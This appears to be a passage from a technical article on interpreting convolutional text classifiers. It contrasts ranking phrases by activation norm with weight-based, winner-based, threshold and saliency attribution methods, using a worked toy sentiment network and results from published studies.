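The small network has no biases and only one branch, so neither complication arises. The table below contains the columns Johnson and Zhang's procedure would use and the norms Tixier's would use. Filter 1 has the most negative output weight and filter 2 the most positive. Filter 3 has an output weight of zero, so Johnson and Zhang's procedure would never examine it.

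| Region | Filter 1 (negative class) | Filter 2 (positive class) | Norm over all three filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull plot | **2** | 0 | √(4 + 9) = 3.61 |
| plot but | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| but truly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| truly superb | 0 | **3** | 3 |
| superb acting | 0 | 2 | **√(4 + 16) = 4.47** |

Johnson and Zhang's procedure ranks "truly superb" first for the positive class and "dull plot" first for the negative class. Ranking by norm puts "superb acting" first, "dull plot" second and "truly superb" third. "Superb acting" comes first because of filter 3, which contributes 16 of the 20 in the phrase's sum of squares but has no effect on the score. Without filter 3, the norm of "superb acting" would be 2, and "truly superb" would rank first.

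The procedures overlap because a vector's norm is never smaller than its largest component, so any region that strongly activates one of Johnson and Zhang's chosen filters also has a large norm. This may be why Tixier treats the norm as a version of their method. Baker and colleagues also credit Johnson and Zhang when they use it. But a region can have a large norm without strongly activating any of the chosen filters. A norm of 10 can come from a single activation of 10 in an important filter, from an activation of 10 in a filter that the final layer ignores, or from a hundred activations of 1.

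The two procedures also assign classes to phrases differently. Johnson and Zhang take the class from the filter's output weight. The norm doesn't indicate a class, so a phrase ranked by norm can only take the class of the document it appears in. The small network classifies its review as positive, so ranking by norm would make "dull plot" the second most predictive phrase for a positive review.

If the output weights were instead +1 for filter 1 and −1 for filter 2, the score would change from +1 to −1, and the probability of a positive review from 73% to 27%. In Johnson and Zhang's procedure, "truly superb" would move to the negative class and "dull plot" to the positive one. The norms would stay the same, and "superb acting" would become the top phrase for a negative review. This example doesn't show whether a high norm still tends to indicate influence in a trained network, since training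 adjusts the filters and output weights together.

The norm does have two practical advantages. It uses every filter, whereas Johnson and Zhang's table covers ten out of 1,000, and they don't report how much of a typical prediction depends on those ten. It also ranks the phrases in any single document, including a review that contains none of the phrases on Johnson and Zhang's lists. Those lists draw on the whole training set and describe what the network has learned in general. Jacovi and colleagues call this model interpretability and distinguish it from prediction interpretability, which explains how the network reached a particular output.

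## When a high norm means influence and when it does not

Tixier's notes list phrases found by ranking regions by norm, but they don't explain why a high norm should mean influence. For a network with a single linear layer after pooling, a short derivation shows that the norm limits how much a region can contribute to the score, but a region with a very high norm may still contribute nothing.

### The most a region can contribute

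Since each pooled value comes from a winning region, one can group the terms of the class score by region. Write $J_i$ for the set of filters that region *i* wins, giving any tied filter to the earliest of the tied regions. The region's contribution is

$$K_i = \sum_{j \in J_i} W_j\, C_{ij}$$

and the score is the sum of all contributions plus the final layer's bias, $z = b + \sum_i K_i$. In the small network, "dull plot" contributes −2, "truly superb" contributes +3 and the other regions contribute 0, which gives the score of +1.

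The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that if one multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, the size of the result is at most the product of the two lists' norms. Applied to the output weights and activations of the filters that region *i* wins, it gives

$$|K_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{j \in J_i} W_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j \in J_i} C_{ij}^2} \;\le\; \lVert W \rVert\, \lVert c_i \rVert$$

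The second step brings in the filters that the region doesn't win, which can only make the two norms larger.

A region with a small norm therefore can't make a large contribution. Since ‖*W*‖ is the same for every region, ranking regions by norm also ranks them by the most they could contribute. In the small network, ‖*W*‖ is √2, or about 1.41.

| Region | Norm | Upper limit on contribution | Actual contribution |
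|---|---|---|---|
| superb acting | 4.47 | 6.32 | 0 |
| dull plot | 3.61 | 5.10 | −2 |
| truly superb | 3 | 4.24 | +3 |
| plot but | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| but truly | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Most regions will fall far short of their limit. To reach it, a region would need the highest activation for every filter with a nonzero output weight, and its activations would have to be proportional to those weights. With ReLU this is impossible if the weights have both signs, because activations are never negative.

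In some networks, training caps the norm of each class's output weights, so the limit can be calculated from a region's norm alone. Kim scaled a class's weights back to a norm of 3 whenever they exceeded it during training. He then halved the weights for testing to compensate for dropout, which sets a random half of the pooled values to zero during training. The weights for each class therefore have a norm of at most 1.5 at test time, and a region with a norm of 0.2 can raise or lower a class score by at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

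The same limit applies to the effect of removing a region's row from the table. Each filter that had its highest value at that region then takes its next-highest value, so with ReLU the drop is never larger than the region's own activation. The effect is often smaller than the region's contribution. For example, removing "truly superb" would lower the score by 1, although its contribution is 3.

The guarantee covers one region at a time, so it isn't safe to ignore all low-norm regions as a group. Suppose a network has 100 filters with output weights of 0.3, and 100 different regions each provide the maximum activation for one filter, with a value of 1. Each region contributes only 0.3, but together they add 30 to the score.

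The derivation also requires the pooled features to feed directly into a linear output layer. If the network has a hidden layer after pooling, each hidden unit combines the outputs of several filters, so the score no longer splits into one term per filter. One can still bound the effect of removing a row, but the constant in the bound depends on the weights of both layers.

### How a region gets a high norm without supporting the prediction

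"Superb acting" has the highest norm in the small network but contributes nothing, because filter 3 has no output weight and filter 2 takes its maximum from "truly superb". The norm still counts the phrase's activations on both filters in full.

Trained networks can also contain filters that do almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues found one in a network for movie reviews. The network's accuracy didn't fall when they set 99.99% of that filter's pooled values to zero and also removed low values from the other filters. Activating such a filter raises a phrase's norm but barely increases its influence.

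It is even more common for a region to supply none of the useful maxima, especially in long documents, where most regions supply no maximum at all. Some of these regions may still have high norms, for example because their activations are only slightly lower than those of a similar phrase elsewhere in the text.

"Dull plot" has the second-highest norm, but it lowers the score by 2. With ReLU, whether a contribution raises or lowers the score depends only on the output weights, which the norm doesn't include.

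In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) studied a sentiment network of Kim's type with 256 filters and found that almost every filter favored either positive or negative sentiment. They also switched off the filters one at a time, and for most of 100 test inputs, the positive and negative effects on the score largely canceled. A list of high-norm phrases from such a network is therefore likely to mix evidence for the prediction with evidence against it.

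With more than two classes, a region contributes separately to each class score but still has only one norm. A region that adds 2 to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A high norm could come from such a region or from one that strongly favors a single class.

### How the same classifier can give different rankings

Doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles all its activations. Halving its output weight cancels the change, so each document's score stays the same. The contributions also stay the same, but the norms change. The table below shows the effect of this kind of rescaling on the small network.

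| Region | Original norm | Filter 2 doubled, output weight +1/2 | Filter 1 tripled, output weight −1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb acting | **4.47** | 5.66 | 4.47 |
| dull plot | 3.61 | 3.61 | **6.71** |
| truly superb | 3 | **6** | 3 |

Any of the three phrases can rank first by norm, even though all three networks make identical predictions for every text. The norm ranking therefore depends partly on how the network divides its computation between the filters and the final layer.

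This is also why norms from branches with different window sizes aren't comparable. Each branch has its own part of *W*, and therefore its own constant in the upper limit. Suppose the output weights have a norm of 0.5 for the three-word branch and 2 for the five-word branch. A three-word region with a norm of 8 can then contribute at most 4, while a five-word region with a norm of 3 can contribute up to 6. Norms also depend on the number of filters. Duplicating every filter in a branch and halving the output weights leaves the score unchanged but multiplies the norms in that branch by √2.

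Using a different kind of norm doesn't solve these problems. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a similar limit for the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values instead of squares:

$$|K_i| \le \max_j |W_j| \cdot \sum_j |C_{ij}|$$

In the small network, the L1 norms are 6 for "superb acting", 5 for "dull plot" and 3 for "truly superb", the same order as before. In other networks, the L1 norm and the usual L2 norm can rank regions differently. Both give valid upper limits, but neither accounts for which filters have their highest activation at a region or what those filters' output weights are.

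Tixier's formula creates an additional problem by adding the bias after ReLU. Suppose filter 2 has a bias of −2 and the final layer has a bias of +2 to make up for it. The predictions are the same as before, but every value in filter 2's column is now lower by 2:

| Region | Region vector | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| dull plot | (2, −2, 3) | 4.12 |
| superb acting | (0, 0, 4) | 4 |
| plot but | (0, −2, 2) | 2.83 |
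| but truly | (0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| truly superb | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

"Truly superb" now shares last place with "but truly". "Plot but" ranks above both, partly because filter 2 doesn't respond to it at all. A bias added after ReLU changes the score by the same amount for every document, so it provides no evidence about any phrase. Subtracting it from each column before computing the norms restores the original ranking. Many networks don't need this correction because they add the bias before the nonlinearity, as do the standard convolution layers in Keras, the library Tixier used for the accompanying code.

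### Why training may bring norm and influence together

The examples so far use weights chosen by hand, and training might avoid such combinations. *Using Company Specific Headlines and Convolutional Neural Networks to Predict Stock Fluctuations* (2020) makes the usual argument that it does, which is that training tunes the filters to give large values to phrases relevant to the classification.

This argument has a basis in how the network trains. Suppose the small network trains on its review, labeled positive. It predicts 0.73, so the error is 0.27. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each output weight in proportion to the error times the filter's pooled value. The changes for the three filters are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, so filter 3's output weight rises the most. If topic words were more common in positive reviews, this weight would soon grow, and the filter's large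 activations would influence predictions. If topic words are equally common in both classes, the increases and decreases roughly cancel, and the weight stays near zero.

Training also changes the filters. On a positive review, it raises the winning values of filters with positive output weights and lowers those of filters with negative weights. On a negative review, it does the opposite. Over many reviews, a filter can end up giving its highest values to phrases typical of one class.

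In Jacovi and colleagues' network for electronics reviews, the top phrases for nine trained filters scored from 5.36 ("absolutely gorgeous .") to 7.31 ("poorly designed junk"), with "utterly useless ." (6.33) and "still working perfect" (6.42) in between. These filters were therefore on fairly similar scales. Ranking by norm should work better in such a network than in one where a few filters have much larger values than the rest.

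But this mechanism doesn't remove all the causes of misleading norms. When a filter's output weight is zero, the error has no effect on the filter's own weights, so nothing makes its activations smaller. Regions that lose every maximum don't affect the update either, and their values change only because they share filters with the winning regions. Training also encourages large values for strong evidence of either class, so a high norm still doesn't show which class a region supports.

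Weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights during training, could help if it covers both layers. For a given product of filter scale and output weight, the penalty is smallest when the filter's weights and its output weights have equal norms. This discourages large filters with tiny output weights, and it shrinks filters that the final layer doesn't use. Kim's cap doesn't have this effect because it limits only the output weights. How closely norm and influence agree therefore depends on the network and its training, and can only be determined by experiment.

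### Does the largest value within a filter matter most?

Kim describes max-pooling as a way to capture "the most important feature—one with the highest value" from each feature map. In *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, Avinash Madasu and Vijjini Anvesh Rao dispute that the highest value marks the most important feature, because accuracy varied irregularly when they pooled the *n*-th highest value instead. This happened on all five of their datasets, which were three sets of movie reviews, one of questions, and one of subjective and objective sentences.

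The paper doesn't state whether the network was retrained for each *n*. Retraining seems more likely, because without it accuracy would probably fall fairly steadily as *n* grows and fewer documents contain *n* strong matches. If the network was retrained, its filters could have adapted to each *n*. For example, when windows overlap, one strong word appears in several regions, so a filter can learn to detect it through its second-highest value. In that case, the conclusion wouldn't carry over to a network trained to use the maximum.

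Even without retraining, stable accuracy would be weak evidence, because a prediction can stay the same without the maxima even though the original score came entirely from them. If the small network pools each filter's second-highest value instead, the pooled values become 0, 2 and 3, and the score rises from +1 to +2. With the third-highest values, they are 0, 1 and 2, and the score is +1 again. The prediction stays positive because "superb" and "truly" each appear in two regions, while "dull" appears in only one.

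Some of the irregularity could also be noise. Zhang and Wallace found that average accuracy could vary by up to 1.5 percentage points between repeated runs of the same network, and Madasu and Rao don't mention repeating their own runs. Zhang and Wallace did repeat their pooling experiments, and the pooling rule clearly mattered. Averaging over short stretches of the feature map did much worse than taking the maximum on the two datasets where they compared the two.

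Madasu and Rao also looked at which words supplied the maxima in reviews that a network with one-word windows had misclassified. In "it is also stupider", the word "is" supplied nearly half of them. In another review, "disintegration" supplied almost none, although they considered it important for the sentiment. Because the network misclassified these reviews, the unexpected counts may accurately reflect what went wrong. The counts also include every filter equally, regardless of its output weight or the size of its maximum. These examples show that a word can supply many maxima without being good evidence of sentiment, but they don't show whether the word influenced the network.

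### Does activation size identify the filters that matter?

Ranking by norm also relies on comparing values from different filters, which the *n*-th highest value experiment doesn't test. In a more relevant test, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared each filter's activation in their sentiment network with the change in the score when they switched the filter off. Over 100 inputs, the average correlation was only 0.19, compared with 0.88 for a gradient-based measure they propose.

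This correlation is low partly because activations are never negative, while effects can be positive or negative, so a filter with a large activation and a large negative effect lowers the correlation. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report how well activations predict the absolute size of the effects. Their result shows that activation is a poor guide to which filters support a prediction, but it is less clear whether activation is also a poor guide to which filters influence the prediction in either direction. They also score filters one at a time, whereas a norm combines all the values of one region. Their network has a hidden layer of ten units after pooling, so the simple formula for contributions doesn't apply to it.

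Studies of image networks support the same conclusion. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) selected small groups of units to recognize a particular class. Groups chosen by activation did considerably worse than groups chosen by their measured influence on the output.

An experiment in *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests both parts of the argument, that low activation rules out influence and that high activation doesn't guarantee it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers set some of these features to zero on questions the model had answered correctly and checked how often the answer still matched exactly.

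| Features set to zero | Answers that still matched |
|---|---|
| 10 least active | 98.51% |
| 10 most active | 91.81% |
| 10 most influential, by a gradient-based estimate | 51.21% |

Removing the least active features made almost no difference. Removing the most active ones did more damage, but far less than removing those with the highest estimated influence. This is what we would expect if activation size only limits influence. The comparison with a convolutional text classifier is loose, though, because a language model has many layers after these features and no max-pooling.

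The strongest evidence for magnitude comes from Marzban and Crick's *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data* (2020). They trained a network with two convolution layers on movie reviews and scored every word in the vocabulary by how strongly it could activate the first layer's filters. To score a word, they multiplied each number in its vector by each corresponding filter weight and added up the absolute values. They then trained new networks on different parts of the vocabulary.

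| Words kept | Number of words | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23,363 | 85.33% |
| Top 5% by score | 1,169 | 84.42% |
| All except the top 5% | 22,194 | 74.52% |
| Random 5% | 1,169 | 64.29% |

The top 5% of words clearly contain most of the information needed for the task. But the random words may have done badly simply because most words in a vocabulary are rare, so a random 5% covers little of the text. Marzban and Crick didn't compare the top words with other words of similar frequency. Their formula also ignores cancellation between positive and negative terms, so a word with a long vector can score highly even if no filter gives it a high value. And because they trained new networks, the results show that the words are useful for classifying reviews, but not how much each one influenced the original network.

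Recent papers use activation size both alone and combined with outgoing weights. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) uses the norm of each word's internal vector in a small language model as its "activation strength" and labels roughly the top quarter of words in a sentence as high. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies each neuron's activation by the norm of its outgoing weights, on the grounds that activation alone shows how strongly a neuron responds but not how much it affects the next layer. This would correct for filters like filter 3, whose output weight is zero, but the product has no sign, so it couldn't show that "dull plot" counts against a positive review.

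## Adding output weights, winners and thresholds to the reading

Ranking regions by norm uses neither the output weights *W* nor information about which regions won. A program that has run the network has both, so it can connect each phrase to a class with almost no extra computation.

### Weighting every activation

The smallest change is to multiply each activation by its filter's output weight before adding up the row. If $W_{cj}$ is the weight of filter *j* for class *c*, region *i* gets the score

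$$s_i^c = \sum_j W_{cj}\, C_{ij}$$

This is class activation mapping, which began as a way to locate objects in images. *Task-specific Word Identification from Short Texts Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Yuan, Wu and Xiang, 2017) applies it to short texts, and *Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning* (2017) uses it to find sentiment words in movie reviews.

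The table compares the norms in the small network with these weighted scores. The last column keeps only the activations that win.

| Region | Norm | All activations, weighted | Winning activations, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull plot | 3.61 | −2 | −2 |
| plot but | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| but truly | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| truly superb | 3 | +3 | +3 |
| superb acting | 4.47 | +2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **+4** | **+1** |

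The output weights fix two problems with the norm. Filter 3 no longer counts, because its weight is zero, and "dull plot" now has a negative score. But "superb acting" still gets +2, even though max-pooling discards its value for filter 2. The scores add up to +4, while the network's actual score is +1, because a weighted score is what a region would contribute if it won every filter.

With average pooling, the weighted scores are exact once divided by the number of regions. Yuan and colleagues trained networks with 100 one-word filters on two sets of movie reviews, using both kinds of pooling. They then checked how often the top-scoring word in a review was in a dictionary of 6,789 sentiment words.

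| Reviews | Pooling | Classification accuracy | Top word in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Review dataset | maximum | 78.3% | 61.0% |
| Movie Review dataset | average | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | maximum | 82.3% | 68.4% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | average | 81.2% | 71.2% |

The max-pooling networks classified slightly better, but their top words matched the dictionary less often. Yuan and colleagues think max-pooling drops too much information. The mismatch may also arise because the weighted scores describe an average-pooling network exactly but a max-pooling network only loosely. Matching a dictionary measures whether the chosen words look right to people. The words that most often ranked high in negative reviews under max-pooling were "too", "not" and "no". A network could well rely on these, whether or not a dictionary lists them as sentiment words.

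The method is more useful where no dictionary exists. Yuan and colleagues also trained a network with two-word windows to separate 400 genuine positive hotel reviews from 400 fake ones. In one fake review, the top phrases were "luxurious atmosphere", "upscale aesthetic" and "modern design". In a genuine one, they included "PriceLine room" and "Thursday night". They conclude that the fake reviews rely on strong adjectives, while the genuine ones mention more specific details.

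### Crediting only the winners

Keeping only the winning activations splits the network's score into one contribution from each region. *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) does this by setting to zero every entry of *C* that is below its column's maximum, then passing each remaining row through the final layer. The last column of the table above shows the result for the small network.

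Their rule keeps every entry that equals the maximum, so it needs a correction for ties. In "Dull plot but truly superb truly superb acting", filter 2 gives 3 to both copies of "truly superb" and to "superb truly". Each would receive +3, so the contributions would add up to +7 instead of +1. Crediting only one of the tied regions, or dividing the credit among them, restores the exact sum.

With several classes, only the differences between a phrase's contributions to them matter. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020) therefore subtracts a phrase's average contribution to the other classes from its contribution to the class in question. In its example text, "great pocket pc phone combination", "great" contributed 0.082 to the positive class and −0.097 to the negative class, a difference of 0.179.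 "Great pocket pc" contributed slightly less to the positive class (0.079) but lowered the negative class's score more (−0.113), so its difference of 0.192 ranks it above "great".

They also shorten the resulting list by looking for phrases that are sufficient or necessary for the prediction. A phrase is necessary if the predicted class changes when they set the pooled values of all the filters it won to zero. A group of supporting phrases is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same when they zero the pooled values of the filters won by every other supporting phrase and leave those won by opposing phrases unchanged. For the question "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?", "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient for the network to predict that the answer is a number.

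The test can also expose errors. One of their sentiment networks classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative. The word "not" was necessary for this prediction, which became positive when it was removed. The network was trained on only 2,250 sentences, and the researchers suggest adding more in which "not" has a favorable meaning.

Setting filters to zero is a stronger intervention than removing the phrase's row from the table. In the small network, "truly superb" is necessary because setting filter 2 to zero gives a score of −2. If we removed only the phrase's row, filter 2 would take the 2 from "superb acting" instead, and the score would be 0. A phrase can therefore count as necessary even when a similar phrase would partly replace it.

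### Deliberate and accidental winners

A list of winners still includes accidental ones, which won only because the other phrases scored even lower. Jacovi and colleagues give examples from a ten-filter network applied to a favorable review of a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Six of the ten filters favored the negative class. The review contained no complaint for them to detect, so one took its maximum from "looking and offers" and another from "good protection".

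Deliberate winners, by contrast, have high values for their filter, probably because they are informative about the class. To separate the two, Jacovi and colleagues look for a threshold for each filter:

1. They give filter *j* a class identity $c_j$, which is the class for which the filter has its largest output weight.
2. They run the network on many documents and record the filter's pooled value for each one, along with whether the network predicted $c_j$.
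3. They choose the lowest threshold *t* whose purity is high enough.

Purity is the share of documents at or above the threshold for which the prediction matches the filter's class:

$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\text{number of documents with } p_j \ge t \text{ and prediction } c_j}{\text{number of documents with } p_j \ge t}$$

Suppose the small network classifies six reviews, three as positive and three as negative. Filter 2, whose class identity is positive, has pooled values of 3, 3 and 2 in the positive reviews and 1, 1 and 0 in the negative ones. At a threshold of 1, five reviews pass and three of them are positive, so the purity is 0.6. At a threshold of 2, only the three positive reviews pass, so the purity is 1. If the required purity is 0.75, the threshold is 2, and both values of 1 count as accidental.

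Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the network needs the values below the thresholds by replacing them with zero. On short movie reviews, thresholds set for a purity of 0.75 removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on electronics reviews were similar. Leaving out the phrases that produced these values makes an explanation much shorter, and in these tests the network classified just as well without them.

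It doesn't show that the accidental phrases had no influence. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that such phrases still affect the classifier's decision. If one of the six reviews has a 2 from filter 1 and an accidental 1 from filter 2, its score is −1. Removing the accidental value changes the score to −2 and lowers the probability of a positive review from 27% to 12%. The predicted class stays the same, but the explanation leaves out part of the original score. Using the network with thresholds to make the predictions as well would avoid this discrepancy.

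Purity also measures correlation with the prediction, and a filter can correlate with a prediction without causing it. Suppose filter 3 had an output weight of +0.01, which would make its class identity positive, and the network tended to classify reviews that mention acting as positive because of other words in them. Filter 3's high values could then pass the purity test, although "superb acting" would contribute only 0.04 through it. This weak effect is visible in the contribution but not in the threshold, so it makes sense to use both.

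A purity level of 0.75 doesn't suit every network either. Jacovi and colleagues point out that when a network has more filters, each filter agrees less closely with the final prediction. The same purity requirement then discards more phrases, so one has to choose the level on held-out data for each network.

### Which words in the phrase mattered

A contribution belongs to a whole phrase, but a filter's raw value is a sum of word scores, one per slot. Cheng and colleagues use this sum to divide a contribution among words, a step they call convolution attribution. The share of the word in slot *k* is its score divided by the filter's raw value before the bias:

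$$\text{share}_{ijk} = \frac{f_{jk} \cdot x_{i+k-1}}{o_{ij}}$$

If the raw value is almost zero, each word gets an equal share. Each word's score for a class is its share multiplied by the region's contribution through the filter, summed over all filters and regions.

In the small network, "truly" contributes 1 and "superb" contributes 2 to filter 2's winning value of 3, so they receive +1 and +2. "Dull" contributes all of filter 1's value and receives −2. The other words receive 0, and the total is again +1. This is the most detailed exact breakdown of the score so far.

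Shares can be negative or exceed 100% when a phrase contains opposing words. In "is not good", the word scores of 2.3, −3.4 and 2.8 add up to 1.7, so "good" has a share of 165% and "not" a share of −200%. Multiplying the shares by the phrase's contribution makes them easier to interpret.

Cheng and colleagues used these word scores to trace predictions back to training examples. Their network assigned a probability of over 99% to the number class for the question "how long would it take to get from earth to mars ?". Only the words "how long" had positive scores for that class, and they also begin training questions such as "how long is the coney island boardwalk ?". The much weaker evidence for another class came from "it take", which also appears in "what does it take to become a lawyer ?". These cases are hand-picked, but they show how word scores can help locate the data behind a mistaken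 association.

Listing a filter's best word for each slot can also give a misleading picture of what the filter detects. In Jacovi and colleagues' network for electronics reviews, the top phrase for one filter was "still working perfect", with a total of 6.42. Combining the best word for each slot gives "saves delight invaluable", which would score 9.0 but no reviewer would write. On average, the best real phrases scored about 30% below the best possible combinations. Some of the top words seem arbitrary, such as "crt" in the first slot. If "crt" rarely appears next to other high-scoring words, its high score has no effect, so nothing in training pushes it down. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that someone could insert such unnatural combinations to mislead a classifier, but they leave this for future work.

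They give two reasons why real phrases don't reach high scores in every slot. First, a filter can detect several families of phrases that use different slots. They clustered the phrases above each filter's threshold by their slot scores, using a method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. In the filter for business reviews, this separated "was super intriguing", with slot scores of 1.01, 3.16 and 5.84, from "go wrong bringing", with 3.97, 4.12 and 1.81. The totals are nearly equal, at 10.01 and 9.90, so the activation alone can't distinguish the two families.

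Second, a slot may rule words out. To find examples, Jacovi and colleagues took each filter's top phrases and searched for phrases that differ by one word but fall below the threshold. They call these negative n-grams. The table shows some for a filter from the electronics network.

| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
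| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| am very satisfied | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

The phrase "'m really upset" scores low mainly because it lacks a word like "pleased". "'M not pleased" has that word, but "not" cancels much of its effect. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish these cases by leaving out the negative slot score and checking whether the phrase would then pass the threshold. With a threshold of 5, for example, "'m not pleased" would pass with 7.64, while "'m really upset" would still fail with 4.45.

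A list of winners can miss the effect of negative n-grams. If a review contains "'m not pleased", the activation of the filter for satisfied customers stays low, and the review doesn't get the points that "'m really pleased" would have added. The phrase may not win any filter, so exact credit would give it zero. Finding the effect of "not" requires the slot scores of phrases that lost or fell below the threshold, which max-pooling discards.

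### Networks with a hidden layer

Jacovi and colleagues' thresholds require a single linear layer after pooling, because a filter's class identity comes directly from its output weights. Some current networks meet this condition, such as the one in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024), which passes its pooled values through one fully connected layer. If there is a hidden layer between pooling and the output, a filter can support a class in one document and oppose it in another.

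Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, had a hidden layer of 150 units and so couldn't use the thresholds. They adapted Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, which replaces the output weight with a gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes as a pooled value changes. In Grad-CAM-Text, the effect of filter *j* on class *c* is

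$$E_{cj} = \max\!\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial p_j},\, 0\right) p_j$$

where $z_c$ is the class score before softmax. The maximum with zero removes filters that count against the class. To find counter-evidence, one keeps the negative gradients instead and takes their absolute value. If there is no hidden layer, the gradient is simply the output weight, and the effect of a supporting filter equals its exact contribution.

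The method then converts these effects to phrases. Each word receives the effects of all the filters whose winning region contains it:

$$E_{c,w} = \sum_{j\,:\,w \in N_j} E_{cj}$$

where $N_j$ is filter *j*'s winning region. A phrase's score is the sum over its words, and the method reports the highest-scoring winning regions that don't overlap.

In the small network, filter 2 has an effect of 3 on the positive class and the other filters have none. "Truly" and "superb" each receive 3, so "truly superb" scores 6. "Superb acting" is also a candidate, because it wins filter 3, and it scores 3 for containing "superb". The method drops it because it overlaps with "truly superb". For counter-evidence, filter 1 has an effect of 2, and "dull plot" scores 4.

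These totals are twice the contributions because the sum counts a filter's effect once for each word in its region. This doesn't matter when all windows have the same length. But Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used windows of two, three and four words, so a filter with a four-word window adds twice as much to its phrase as an equally influential filter with a two-word window.

One of their examples is a product review that the network classified as positive with a probability of only 51%. The top evidence was "comfortably in my hand", from the sentence "The handles didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The four-word window left out "didn't fit". The phrase looks like an error in the explanation, but it may accurately show what the network responded to. People who saw only the method's top phrases could often tell which class the network had predicted, but this doesn't show that the method assigns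 credit accurately.

With a hidden layer, gradient times value may give the wrong credit, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a hidden unit adds the pooled values of filters 1 and 2, subtracts 4 and applies ReLU. On the small review, it produces 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. The gradient for each filter is 1, so the filters get credits of 2 and 3. But setting either value to zero would lower the unit's output by only 1.

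Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, try to simplify the hidden layer. A ReLU layer is linear as long as the same hidden units are active, so one can multiply out the layers to get an ordinary output weight for each filter plus a constant. In the example above, the weights are 1 and 1 and the constant is −4. Each pattern of active units has its own list of weights, so a network with many patterns needs many lists, each of which applies to only some of the documents.

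Zhao and colleagues trained a network with 150 filters and 30 hidden units on 20,000 Yelp reviews. It had 621 lists of weights. A small penalty on the size of the weights reduced this to 25, and a larger one to six, three of which applied to only one test review each. Accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% without the penalty to 90.67% with six lists. Merging similar lists left only one, which suggested that the hidden layer was unnecessary, and a network without it reached 90.84%. For sentiment in these reviews, the hidden layer complicated the explanation without improving accuracy. Harder tasks, which they did not test, may be different.

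Zhao and colleagues rank filters by weight alone, so their results can again include accidental winners. In the five most negative reviews, one strongly negative filter selected "rude" three times, but also "school" and "high". Multiplying the weight by the pooled value would show whether those two words lowered the score.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze instead use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the layers and divides each unit's score among its inputs. The usual share is an input's term divided by the total. If the terms are −3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is −1, and the first input gets a share of +3 although it lowered the total. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze divide by the sum of the absolute values, which gives the first input a share of −3/7, or −0.43. This keeps the signs right, but the shares no longer add up to 1, so the contributions don't add up to the score.

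### Projecting activations back onto the words

*Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)* (Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2018) also starts from the activations before pooling, but it reuses the filter weights instead of using the output weights. It multiplies each activation by the weights of its filter, which turns the table back into one vector per word. A word's saliency is the sum of the numbers in its vector.

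Vanni and colleagues wanted to find language patterns that word counts miss. In one movie review, counts of typical words suggested a positive verdict because of words such as "honest" and "entertain". The network correctly classified the review as negative, and the method highlighted text around "and if i am being honest" and "fell asleep". In the training reviews, "asleep" alone was only weakly typical of negative reviews, but "fall" and "asleep" together were strongly typical. Such examples suggest that the activations contain information about word combinations, but the researchers chose to present only cases where word counts fail and their method succeeds.

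The calculation gives little reason to expect a word's saliency to match its influence on the prediction. It uses neither the output weights nor the winners, so how much an activation counts depends on the sum of its filter's weights. The sign of a saliency score is also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every number in the word vectors and filters reverses the sign of every saliency score, but every activation and prediction stays the same because the minus signs cancel. For the same reason, the small network's word scores aren't enough to determine its saliency scores.

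Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *From text saliency to linguistic objects*, where they trained a network to recognize which of 11 US presidents gave a speech. In a passage from Donald Trump's 2017 inaugural address, "poverty" had a high saliency, although Trump used the word less than expected from the whole corpus and it was much more typical of Lyndon Johnson. The saliency marked the word as important but couldn't show whether it counted for or against Trump as the speaker.

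Their weighted version addresses this by changing the network. The projection back to word vectors becomes part of the classifier, and two fully connected layers follow it. To score a word, they pass its vector alone through those layers, using the weights for its position:

$$\text{wTDS}_m = d + U\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + A_m x_m)$$

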